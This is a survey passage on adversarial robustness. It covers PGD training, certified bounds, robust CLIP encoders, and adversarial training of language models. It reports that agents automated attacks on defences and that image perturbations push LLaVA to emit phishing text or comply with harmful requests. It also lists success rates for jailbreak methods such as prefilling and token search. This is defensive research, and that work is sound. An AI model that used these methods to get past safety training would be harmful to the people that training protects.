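Robust accuracy measures only whether an attack succeeded. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded each step of 20-step PGD attacks to see whether the path provides more information. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a small network with two convolutional layers. Durgule trained one version of the network on clean images and two on equal mixtures of clean and PGD examples, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives accuracy under PGD with three restarts.

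| Training | Clean | Attack at 0.1 | Attack at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each network, Durgule then attacked 3,000 correctly classified images from a single random start. The average loss rose similarly on the two PGD-trained networks, ending only 0.052 apart. The networks differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first wrong prediction. The clean-trained network typically failed at the first step. Failures on the network trained at 0.1 were spread over many steps, and the network trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20.

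Durgule concludes that loss curves can look alike even when robustness differs greatly, citing two networks with similar curves but a 60-point gap in robust accuracy. But the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, and the gap appears only at 0.2. At 0.1 the networks differ by about 2 points, so we would expect similar curves. The study does not show that loss curves would miss a large difference measured at the same budget.

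The number of steps to failure also overlaps with robust accuracy, since an image that the model classifies correctly through all 20 steps counts towards robust accuracy. The measure could still help diagnose a weak test, because if many images fail only in the last few steps, a longer attack would probably make more of them fail.

### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks take skilled labour, which is one reason weak defences can go unchallenged. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do the work. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of defences taken from real research code and 87% of a second group, which experts had rewritten as teaching exercises.

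Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe the set-up in an earlier version of the paper. The real group contains 51 implementations from 46 papers, and there are 24 exercises. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual budget. Giving it the defence's paper as well didn't help. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

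In that version, the best agent broke 11 of the 51 real defences, or 21%. The agents worked through four stages. The best one got 31 defences to classify images correctly, computed gradients through 22, ran a useful one-step attack on 13 and completed a successful PGD attack on 11. When a defence obscured its gradients, the agent could follow them but never worked out how to repair them. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

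These figures come from models available in 2025, so they probably understate what current agents can do. They also provide little evidence about PGD training. The benchmark includes only one or a few versions of it, because an attack on one would probably work on the others. Its threshold for a break, half the clean accuracy, also suits PGD training poorly. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, that threshold is 43.57%. AutoAttack leaves 44.04%, so an agent that matched it would not count as breaking the network, even though the network would get more than half of the attacked images wrong.

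### Certified bounds

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that the network answers correctly under every perturbation in the budget. No future attack within that budget can lower it. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack.

One common kind of proof passes ranges of values through the network. Suppose an attacker can set an input anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden units each copy that input, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero. A proof that tracks only the range of each unit has to allow for anything from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, because it ignores the fact that the two copies are always equal. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the proof may fail on an image whose classification no allowed perturbation could change. Certified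 accuracy can therefore be lower than true robust accuracy, while accuracy measured with attacks can be higher.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very small if developers train a network to have tight proofs of robustness. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network of this kind with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. Its designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, which AutoAttack lowered to 93.96%. That leaves only 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images, where AutoAttack failed but robustness has not been proven. The network was also the most robust of the nine MNIST networks in the study, ahead of the PGD-trained one at 88.50%.

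Certification was much less successful on harder images. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet match the robustness measured for adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 with large perturbations. Gowal and colleagues reached the same view that year. The robustness scores of PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks are therefore based on many strong attacks having failed, and no proof guarantees a comparable level of robustness.

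Proofs also depend on the software that produces them. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs. A certificate covers only the perturbations specified in it, so the 93.32% applies only to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

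## Perturbations the network was not trained on

The min-max objective lowers the worst loss within the allowed set S but does not limit the loss outside it. Mądry and colleagues defined S with an ℓ∞ budget and called broader measures of visual similarity an important direction for future research. An attacker can go outside S by making larger changes, concentrating them on a few pixels, or rotating the picture.

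### Larger budgets

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ε = 0.3, stays accurate against smaller perturbations, but its accuracy drops sharply just past 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) reports 91% accuracy at 0.3 and 15% at 0.4 for a network trained this way.

The thresholds in the network's first layer probably explain the sharp drop in accuracy when the budget exceeds 0.3. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that two of the three main filters in the network of Mądry and colleagues respond only to pixels brighter than about 0.3, and the third only to pixels brighter than about 0.7. A budget of 0.3 can bring a black pixel up to the lower threshold or a white pixel down to the upper one, but crossing either threshold takes a larger budget,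 such as 0.4.

Training at a larger perturbation budget from random weights often fails. In the MNIST experiments of Shaeiri and colleagues, the training loss barely fell for budgets above about 0.35. Training solved this within five more epochs when it started from a network already robust at a smaller budget, and accuracy at 0.4 rose to 90%. On CIFAR-10 the same approach had significant drawbacks. The table shows accuracy under 200-step PGD.

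| Training budget on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The MNIST result may overstate the networks' robustness. Shaeiri and colleagues apparently trained networks successfully even at budgets of 0.5 and above, where an attacker can make every image the same uniform grey, so PGD must have missed adversarial examples there. Their final tests used smaller and more numerous steps, but no attack other than PGD.

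### Other norms

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of

(8/255) · √3072 ≈ 1.74

This is more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but an ℓ2 attack within that budget can still exceed the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 by concentrating the perturbation on a few values. Spreading a length of 0.5 evenly over k values changes each by 0.5/√k, which is more than 8/255 whenever k is below 255. With k = 25, each value moves by 25.5 brightness steps.

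The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, allows even more concentrated attacks. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, an attacker can change 12 input values from 0 to 1. Pratyush Maini and colleagues tested such attacks in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had 57.3% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, only about 4 points less than a network trained on ℓ2 examples. Its accuracy was 16.0% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12.

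PGD attacks made the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues look far more robust to ℓ2 attacks than it was, even at a budget of 4.5, where the changes could confuse a person. Tramèr and Boneh trained the same architecture and added the Boundary Attack to their evaluation. This attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image the network gets wrong and moves it towards the original while the prediction stays wrong. The table shows accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.

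| Attack | Trained on ℓ∞ examples | Trained on ℓ2 examples |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Boundary Attack | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| All ℓ2 attacks combined | 11.3% | 71.8% |

PGD alone would make the ℓ∞-trained network look like the more robust of the two, because the thresholds hide the gradients that PGD needs. But an ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to raise 40 black pixels to 0.31, just past the lower threshold, and the loss then jumps. Under the ℓ∞ budget used in training, pixels do not cross the thresholds and the loss stays smooth, so PGD works much better. Anyone who claims robustness in a norm that the network was not trained on should therefore include an attack that doesn't use gradients.

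### Rotations, patches and simulated weather

Shifting a picture by one pixel can change the pixel values near an edge by far more than 8/255, although a person sees the same object. Tramèr and Boneh attacked networks by searching through rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network had 5.9% accuracy under this attack. A network trained on ℓ∞ examples at 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only about 9% under rotations and shifts, as calculated from the averages they report.

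A patch is also far outside the set of perturbations used in training. A 5 × 5 patch covers only 75 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or 2.4%, but the attacker can set each one to any value. Researchers have fooled sign recognisers with patches on stop signs and face recognisers with altered eyeglass frames. These attacks need physical objects and suit only certain kinds of image, so general test suites tend to omit them.

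Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a suite of attacks to measure robustness to attacks that a defender had not foreseen. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using eight attacks at a range of sizes. Three of the attacks use the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. Of the others, Elastic warps the image, JPEG alters the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, and Fog, Snow and Gabor cover parts of the picture with patterns. The attacker optimises each of these alterations, and light snow placed this way fooled networks more effectively than heavy random snow.

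For each attack, the score is

100 · (sum of the network's accuracies at six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

A score of 100 means the network does as well as networks trained for the attack. The unforeseen score is the average of these scores over the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
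| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, best budgets | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training with a moderate ℓ∞ budget tripled the score against unforeseen attacks. Larger budgets lowered that score, while the score against ℓ∞ attacks remained high. ℓ2 training did better and improved robustness to every attack except Fog. Adding ℓ∞ examples to ℓ2 training doubled the computation and raised the score by 0.2. Every attack in the tests targeted a random wrong class, so the networks would do worse against non-targeted attacks, which can succeed by causing any misclassification.

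A companion study, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), found that training on elastic warps gave little robustness to other perturbations and sometimes reduced it. It also found that robustness may transfer at small perturbation sizes but not at larger ones, so testing at only one size can be misleading.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks against 12 attacks. The table shows some of the results.

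| Attack | Trained on ℓ∞, 8/255 | Trained on ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| Small spatial warps (StAdv) | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Colour changes (ReColor) | 56.3% | 33.7% |
| Snow | 36.8% | 24.6% |
| JPEG | 54.0% | 64.2% |
| Worst of all 12 for each image | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Average accuracy over the 12 attacks was 48.7% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 44.3% for the ℓ2-trained one, so the advantage of ℓ2 training on ImageNet did not extend to these attacks and budgets. Both averages are a poor guide to robustness against an attacker who can choose the method, because at least one attack fooled each network on almost every image. Talluri describes a similar result from a 2023 benchmark of 16 networks, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing.

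Unlike adversarial examples, natural corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather are not optimised against the network. Levi and Kontorovich compared adversarially trained networks on 18 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels. Their own method, DBAT, beat the next best by an average of 7.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.82 on CIFAR-100. Yet DBAT is less robust than standard PGD training under AutoAttack, as described earlier. Its higher clean accuracy probably explains much of its advantage on corrupted images. Rankings under AutoAttack are therefore a poor guide to how well adversarially trained networks classify corrupted images.

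### Training on several kinds of perturbation

Developers can add the missing perturbations to training. Tramèr and Boneh studied two objectives for n sets of perturbations, S₁ to Sₙ. The average objective trains on the worst example from every set:

min over θ of E[ (1/n) · Σᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The worst-case objective keeps only the example with the highest loss:

min over θ of E[ maxᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

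If three attacks on an image give losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5, training with the average objective uses all three, with a mean loss of 1.0, while training with the worst-case objective uses only the third. Both objectives need a separate attack for each perturbation set, so the computation needed to make the examples grows in proportion to the number of sets.

Training one network against several types of perturbation usually lowers its accuracy under attack by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training for each attack separately. On CIFAR-10, networks trained only on ℓ∞ or only on ℓ1 examples had accuracies of 71.0% and 66.2% under their own attacks. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, one network could reach 66.2% against an attacker who chooses between the attacks. A network trained on the worst case of the two reached 61.1%.

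Tramèr and Boneh proved that some of this conflict can be unavoidable. They used the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a small ℓ∞ perturbation can reverse the many weak values but not the strong one. An ℓ1 budget of 2 can reverse the strong value but is far too small to reverse all the weak ones. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak values of an input labelled +1, and the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong value of an input labelled −1. Both inputs then typically have a positive strong value and negative weak values. A classifier cannot distinguish them, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, the same total as random guessing.

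Maini and colleagues reduced the practical cost by combining the norms within a single PGD attack. Each step works as follows.

1. Compute the input gradient at the current perturbation.
2. Take one step suited to each norm, and project each result into that norm's budget.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and continue from there.

This attack can move between the perturbation sets, whereas separate attacks each search only one. The candidates share a gradient, so each step needs one backward pass, plus a forward pass for each candidate to compare their losses. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1).

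| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst-case objective | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average objective | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi-norm step | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, the multi-norm step lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points under ℓ∞ attacks and 2.2 on clean images, but tripled accuracy under all attacks combined. On MNIST, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell further, from 90.3% with ℓ∞ training to 62.7% with the multi-norm step. Its accuracy under all three norms was 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the worst-case objective. The two simpler objectives often produced MNIST networks with masked gradients, which did well under PGD but failed under attacks that do not use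 gradients.

Even a network trained on several kinds of perturbation is not guaranteed to withstand mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ noise and rotations, and it was 65.7% accurate against an attacker who could choose either. When the attacker combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise, accuracy fell to 56.0%.

### Adding new attacks later

Retraining from scratch for every new attack is slow, so Dai and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network. They started with 100 epochs of ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, then introduced spatial warps, ℓ∞ noise and colour changes one at a time, with 10 epochs for each. Fine-tuning on the warps alone raised accuracy against them from 2.1% to 54.5%, but lowered accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. After a further round on ℓ∞ noise alone, accuracy against the warps fell to 11.2%.

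To reduce this forgetting, they added a penalty to both the initial training and the fine-tuning:

λ · max over allowed x′ of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂

Here f gives the logits. If an attack can't move the logits far, it can't change the loss much, so the penalty also narrows the gap between different attacks. With the penalty, fine-tuning on the warps lowered ℓ2 accuracy only from 69.8% to 62.2%. The penalty resembles adversarial logit pairing, but the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results come from the full AutoAttack. The tests with warps and colour changes used only 20 steps, so those figures are less reliable.

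The best compromise tested between speed and robustness combined the penalty with fine-tuning on both old and new attacks. The next table compares this method with training from scratch on all four attacks.

| Method | Worst-case accuracy | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst-case objective | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| From scratch, average objective | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 30.8% | 13.2 |
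| Continual training with the penalty | 34.9% | 26.9 |

Most of the 26.9 hours went into the initial training, and each later update took about 3 hours. A developer who learns of a new attack could respond much sooner by updating the network than by retraining it from scratch. However, training from scratch gave more robust networks on CIFAR-100 and a 10-class subset of ImageNet.

Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, tried to avoid forgetting by leaving a large pretrained network unchanged and adding small "expert" modules. Each new attack got its own router, which controlled how the experts were combined, and another network selected a router for each image. After training on seven attacks in sequence on ImageNet, the system had 61% to 64% accuracy under each of them, compared with 41% to 51% for PGD training.

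These results need a stronger test because both systems were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. The seven attacks also differ mainly in how they search for a perturbation, so the comparison provides little evidence of how the systems would handle warps, colour changes, or an attacker who deliberately steers images to the wrong router. Researchers are also applying continual training to language models. *COPA* (2026) trains on nine kinds of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) and replays the older examples on which the defence has become weakest.

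### The dispute over norm-bounded attacks

Kang and colleagues object that real attackers are unlikely to limit themselves to changes that are small under a given norm, or to keep using the same method. Online advertisers, for example, alter their adverts to get past blockers trained on previous ones. The cropped and blurred phishing pages described earlier also support this objection.

Mądry and colleagues regarded robustness to a well-defined class of attacks as a step towards networks that resist attacks in general. A stronger argument is that a defence that fails in this simple case can't be trusted in harder ones. This follows if the attacker can submit any image file, because such an attacker can always change each pixel by up to 8/255. A network that fails under these small changes therefore also fails under the broader threat model. The argument is weaker if the attacker can only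 put stickers on a road sign and can't control individual pixels.

A defence can help against unforeseen attacks while offering little protection against ℓ∞ attacks. Kang and colleagues tested AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations. It raised the unforeseen score of a 50-layer network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved clean accuracy, but its ℓ∞ score was only 6.1. In the same study, even the mildest ℓ∞ training, at 1/255, gave better protection against unforeseen attacks, with a score of 30.7.

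The reply justifies using norm-bounded attacks as a minimum test, but not using them to rank defences. Among the ℓ∞-trained networks in the study, the one trained at 16/255 had the highest ℓ∞ score, but it did worse on unforeseen attacks than the one trained at 4/255 and was 9 points less accurate on clean images.

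## Vision-language and language models

CLIP, a model that matches images to texts, has no fixed list of classes, and a chat model can reply with any text. Before training either model on PGD examples, developers have to choose a loss for the attack to increase.

### Attacking the match between image and text

CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which turn an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on captioned images from the web makes each image's embedding point in nearly the same direction as its caption's, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. In a batch of image-caption pairs, the contrastive loss for image xᵢ with caption tᵢ is

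−log [ exp(cos(f(xᵢ), g(tᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(xᵢ), g(tⱼ))/τ) ]

where τ is a learned constant. A second term does the same for each caption across all the images. This is the cross-entropy loss with the captions in the batch serving as classes. With τ = 0.1, cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 act as logits of 3, 2 and 1, so the correct caption gets a probability of 0.67.

PGD perturbs the image and leaves the captions unchanged. The attack replaces xᵢ with xᵢ + δ, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and takes the usual projected steps. This pushes the image's embedding away from that of its own caption and towards those of the other captions.

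CLIP can classify images from datasets it was not trained on, a task called zero-shot classification. It compares the image with one text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust CLIP* that the original CLIP's accuracy on 13 such datasets averaged 73.1% without an attack and 0.0% under attack at 2/255.

### Three ways to make CLIP robust

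*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) introduced TeCoA, which fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images and their class labels, using a cross-entropy loss over the class texts. According to *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), the original version used two PGD steps at 1/255. It raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

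Schlarmann and colleagues identified two weaknesses in TeCoA. It trains only against the texts for ImageNet's classes, so it can distort how the encoder represents everything else. Its loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so training can change the length arbitrarily. This matters because chat models built on CLIP use the whole embedding.

Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels or texts. It minimises

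max over δ in S of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

where f₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed. Training keeps the embedding of every attacked image close to the original embedding of the clean one. Since δ = 0 is in S, it also preserves the clean embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if an embedding moves by 5% of its original length, its cosine with any text changes by at most 0.1.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained a new model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start of pretraining, using the contrastive loss above. They compared it with TeCoA and FARE networks that Schlarmann and colleagues had trained with larger budgets and more steps than the original TeCoA. They attacked the networks with two versions of APGD, each with 100 steps. The last two columns show their average results over nine datasets, including CIFAR-10 and collections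 of cars, flowers and satellite images.

| Network | Training attack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Nine others, clean | Nine others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 76.6% | 0.0% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 10 steps, 2/255 | 80.1% | 35.7% | 54.8% | 19.8% |
| FARE | 10 steps, 2/255 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 64.1% | 13.2% |
| TeCoA | 10 steps, 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
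| FARE | 10 steps, 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 2 to 4 steps, 4/255 then 8/255 | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On the other datasets, FARE trained at 4/255 is about as robust as TeCoA and almost 9 percentage points more accurate on clean images. ΔCLIP is far more robust than both and loses almost no clean accuracy on average. The largest gap is on cars, where ΔCLIP has 88.0% robust accuracy and FARE has 12.7%. ΔCLIP does badly on satellite images, with 37.8% clean accuracy and 5.0% robust accuracy.

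The result can't be attributed to adversarial pretraining alone, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network, takes larger images and was trained on a different set of about a billion captioned images. Still, it fits the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which extra training images raised both clean and robust accuracy.

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for two passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation that went into the original CLIP. ΔCLIP required far more computation, processing 5.76 billion samples in about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. To save time, its training used small images of 112 × 112 pixels, attacked with only two steps, for nearly 90% of those samples.

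### Captions instead of class labels

Few developers can afford to repeat CLIP's pretraining, so most later work has tried to improve fine-tuning. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, measured how training attacks change the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and text embeddings. TeCoA's attack lowered the similarity to the class label from 0.285 to 0.120, but lowered the similarity to a detailed caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. An attack on both the caption and the image's original embedding lowered the caption similarity to 0.091, so training against it requires the network to preserve more of the image's content.

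Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, tested a similar combination, called DAFT. DAFT extends FARE's loss with a term that keeps each attacked image closer to its own caption than to the most similar other caption in the batch. They trained every version on the same captioned photographs, with 10 PGD steps at 4/255. The table gives average scores under attack at 2/255. The captioning score measures overlap with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

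| Training loss | Zero-shot classification | Captioning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding and class labels | 26.5% | 26.3 | 25.9% |
| Captions only | 33.7% | 30.1 | 24.2% |
| Original embedding only (FARE) | 37.7% | 39.2 | 29.0% |
| Original embedding and captions (DAFT) | 38.9% | 41.5 | 30.1% |

Most of DAFT's robustness comes from preserving the original embedding. Using captions improves classification by only about one point, while using class labels lowers it by 11 points. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a larger average gain over FARE, 6.4%, but its main tests use a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

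Some variants of TeCoA do much worse than TeCoA itself under strong attacks. TGA-ZSR adds a term meant to make TeCoA more robust by guiding the network's attention. When Waseda and colleagues tested both with AutoAttack at 4/255, TGA-ZSR averaged 10.3% accuracy on 16 zero-shot datasets and TeCoA averaged 21.8%.

### Chat models built on a robust encoder

LLaVA, an open chat model that answers questions about pictures, passes CLIP's image embeddings to a language model. Because FARE preserves these embeddings, developers can replace CLIP's encoder in LLaVA with FARE's without retraining anything else.

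*Double Visual Defense* also applies PGD to instruction tuning, the stage in which LLaVA learns to answer questions. The attack changes the image to raise the loss on the next word of the correct answer. This training made the chat model more robust when it used ΔCLIP, but failed completely with the ordinary CLIP encoder. The table shows accuracy on a standard set of questions about photographs. The TeCoA and FARE encoders are the ones trained at 4/255.

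| LLaVA's image encoder | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, with adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

An attacker may instead want the model to produce one exact sentence, such as one containing a link to a phishing site or false financial news. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six such sentences on 25 images each, with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The attack always succeeded against the original encoder and never against TeCoA or FARE encoders trained at 4/255. It needed up to 10,000 steps and was much less successful with 500, even against the undefended model.

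That protection weakens quickly when perturbations exceed the training budget. *Double Visual Defense* reports that at 16/255 the attack succeeded 65.0% of the time with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with the last model in the table. TeCoA's advantage over FARE may partly be because it relied less on the image, since its captions matched the attacked pictures worst.

A robust encoder also changes how the chat model behaves without an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether the model reports objects that are not in the picture. It scored 84.5 with CLIP, 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA, where higher is better. Accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 37.1% with CLIP to 27.6% with FARE and 20.7% with TeCoA. ΔCLIP avoids most of this damage. In a separate test, its object score was 84.8, against 85.9 for CLIP.

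Images can also get a chat model past its safety training. In one test, LLaVA with its original encoder complied with 24 of 40 harmful requests when shown an image attacked at 16/255, compared with 15 when it used FARE. But with FARE it complied with 13 even when the image was clean, and a robust image encoder can't prevent those. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

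### Why PGD can't edit text directly

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD makes many small changes to an input, but there is no token slightly different from "dog", so an attacker has to swap or add whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of 20 added tokens.

Attackers therefore use search methods, some of which use gradients as a guide and then test many candidates. In 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, which trains a model on examples found this way. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for each R2D2 weight update on a single GPU.

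They avoided the search by attacking the embeddings that the model's first layer substitutes for tokens, since an embedding can change by any small amount. The attacker may add a perturbation δᵢ of ℓ2 length at most ε to the embedding of each token i in the prompt. They set ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the typical length of an embedding. With this attack, a weight update took 3.2 seconds.

The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any tokens, so an attacker couldn't produce them by typing text. A text attacker can add tokens or swap one for another, which usually moves an embedding much further than ε. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so the min-max argument doesn't cover text attacks, and only experiments can show whether the robustness carries over.

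### Embedding-space training step by step

CAT, a method by Xhonneux and colleagues, uses harmful requests x, each paired with a safe reply y (a refusal) and an unsafe reply ŷ. It also uses a separate set of ordinary conversations.

1. Draw a batch of harmful requests and convert their tokens to embeddings.
2. With the weights fixed, repeat 10 times: compute the gradient of the unsafe reply's log-probability with respect to δ, move δ so that the unsafe reply becomes more likely, and shorten any δᵢ that is longer than ε.
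3. On the perturbed request, compute the loss −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ), which is low when the refusal is likely and the unsafe reply is not.
4. Add the ordinary training loss on the normal conversations, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.
5. Update a small set of added weights to lower the total, and return to step 1.

The log-probability of the unsafe reply has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it while making everything else worse. CAT therefore gives each part of the loss in step 3 almost no weight once that part falls below a cut-off. A variant called CAPO compares the probabilities of both replies with those under the original model. This keeps the trained model close to the original and removes the need for ordinary conversations in the training data.

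Latent adversarial training perturbs a network's internal activations rather than its input. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used PGD to perturb the activations of the prompt's tokens at four layers, with a separate ℓ2 budget for each layer. They reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so training there might remove the cause of a harmful reply more thoroughly. A later recipe in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps and an ℓ2 budget of 6.0.

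### Results against text attacks

Adversarial training on embeddings also protects against attacks that use real text. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against a model of the same size and family trained with CAT. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without the embedding attack, robustness didn't improve, so the fine-tuning alone wasn't responsible. One CAPO model withstood all three of their main attacks, but they tested only 40 harmful requests, and no successes in 40 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

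Sheshadri and colleagues combined embedding and latent attacks with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
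| Supplying the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Token search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example dialogues and token search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The extra training took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, but the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues could still get past the defence by hand, so the success rates of the five attacks tested don't show how often the best possible attack would succeed.

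Estimates of how much computation a method saves depend on the measure. For a Llama 2 model, one method needed over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

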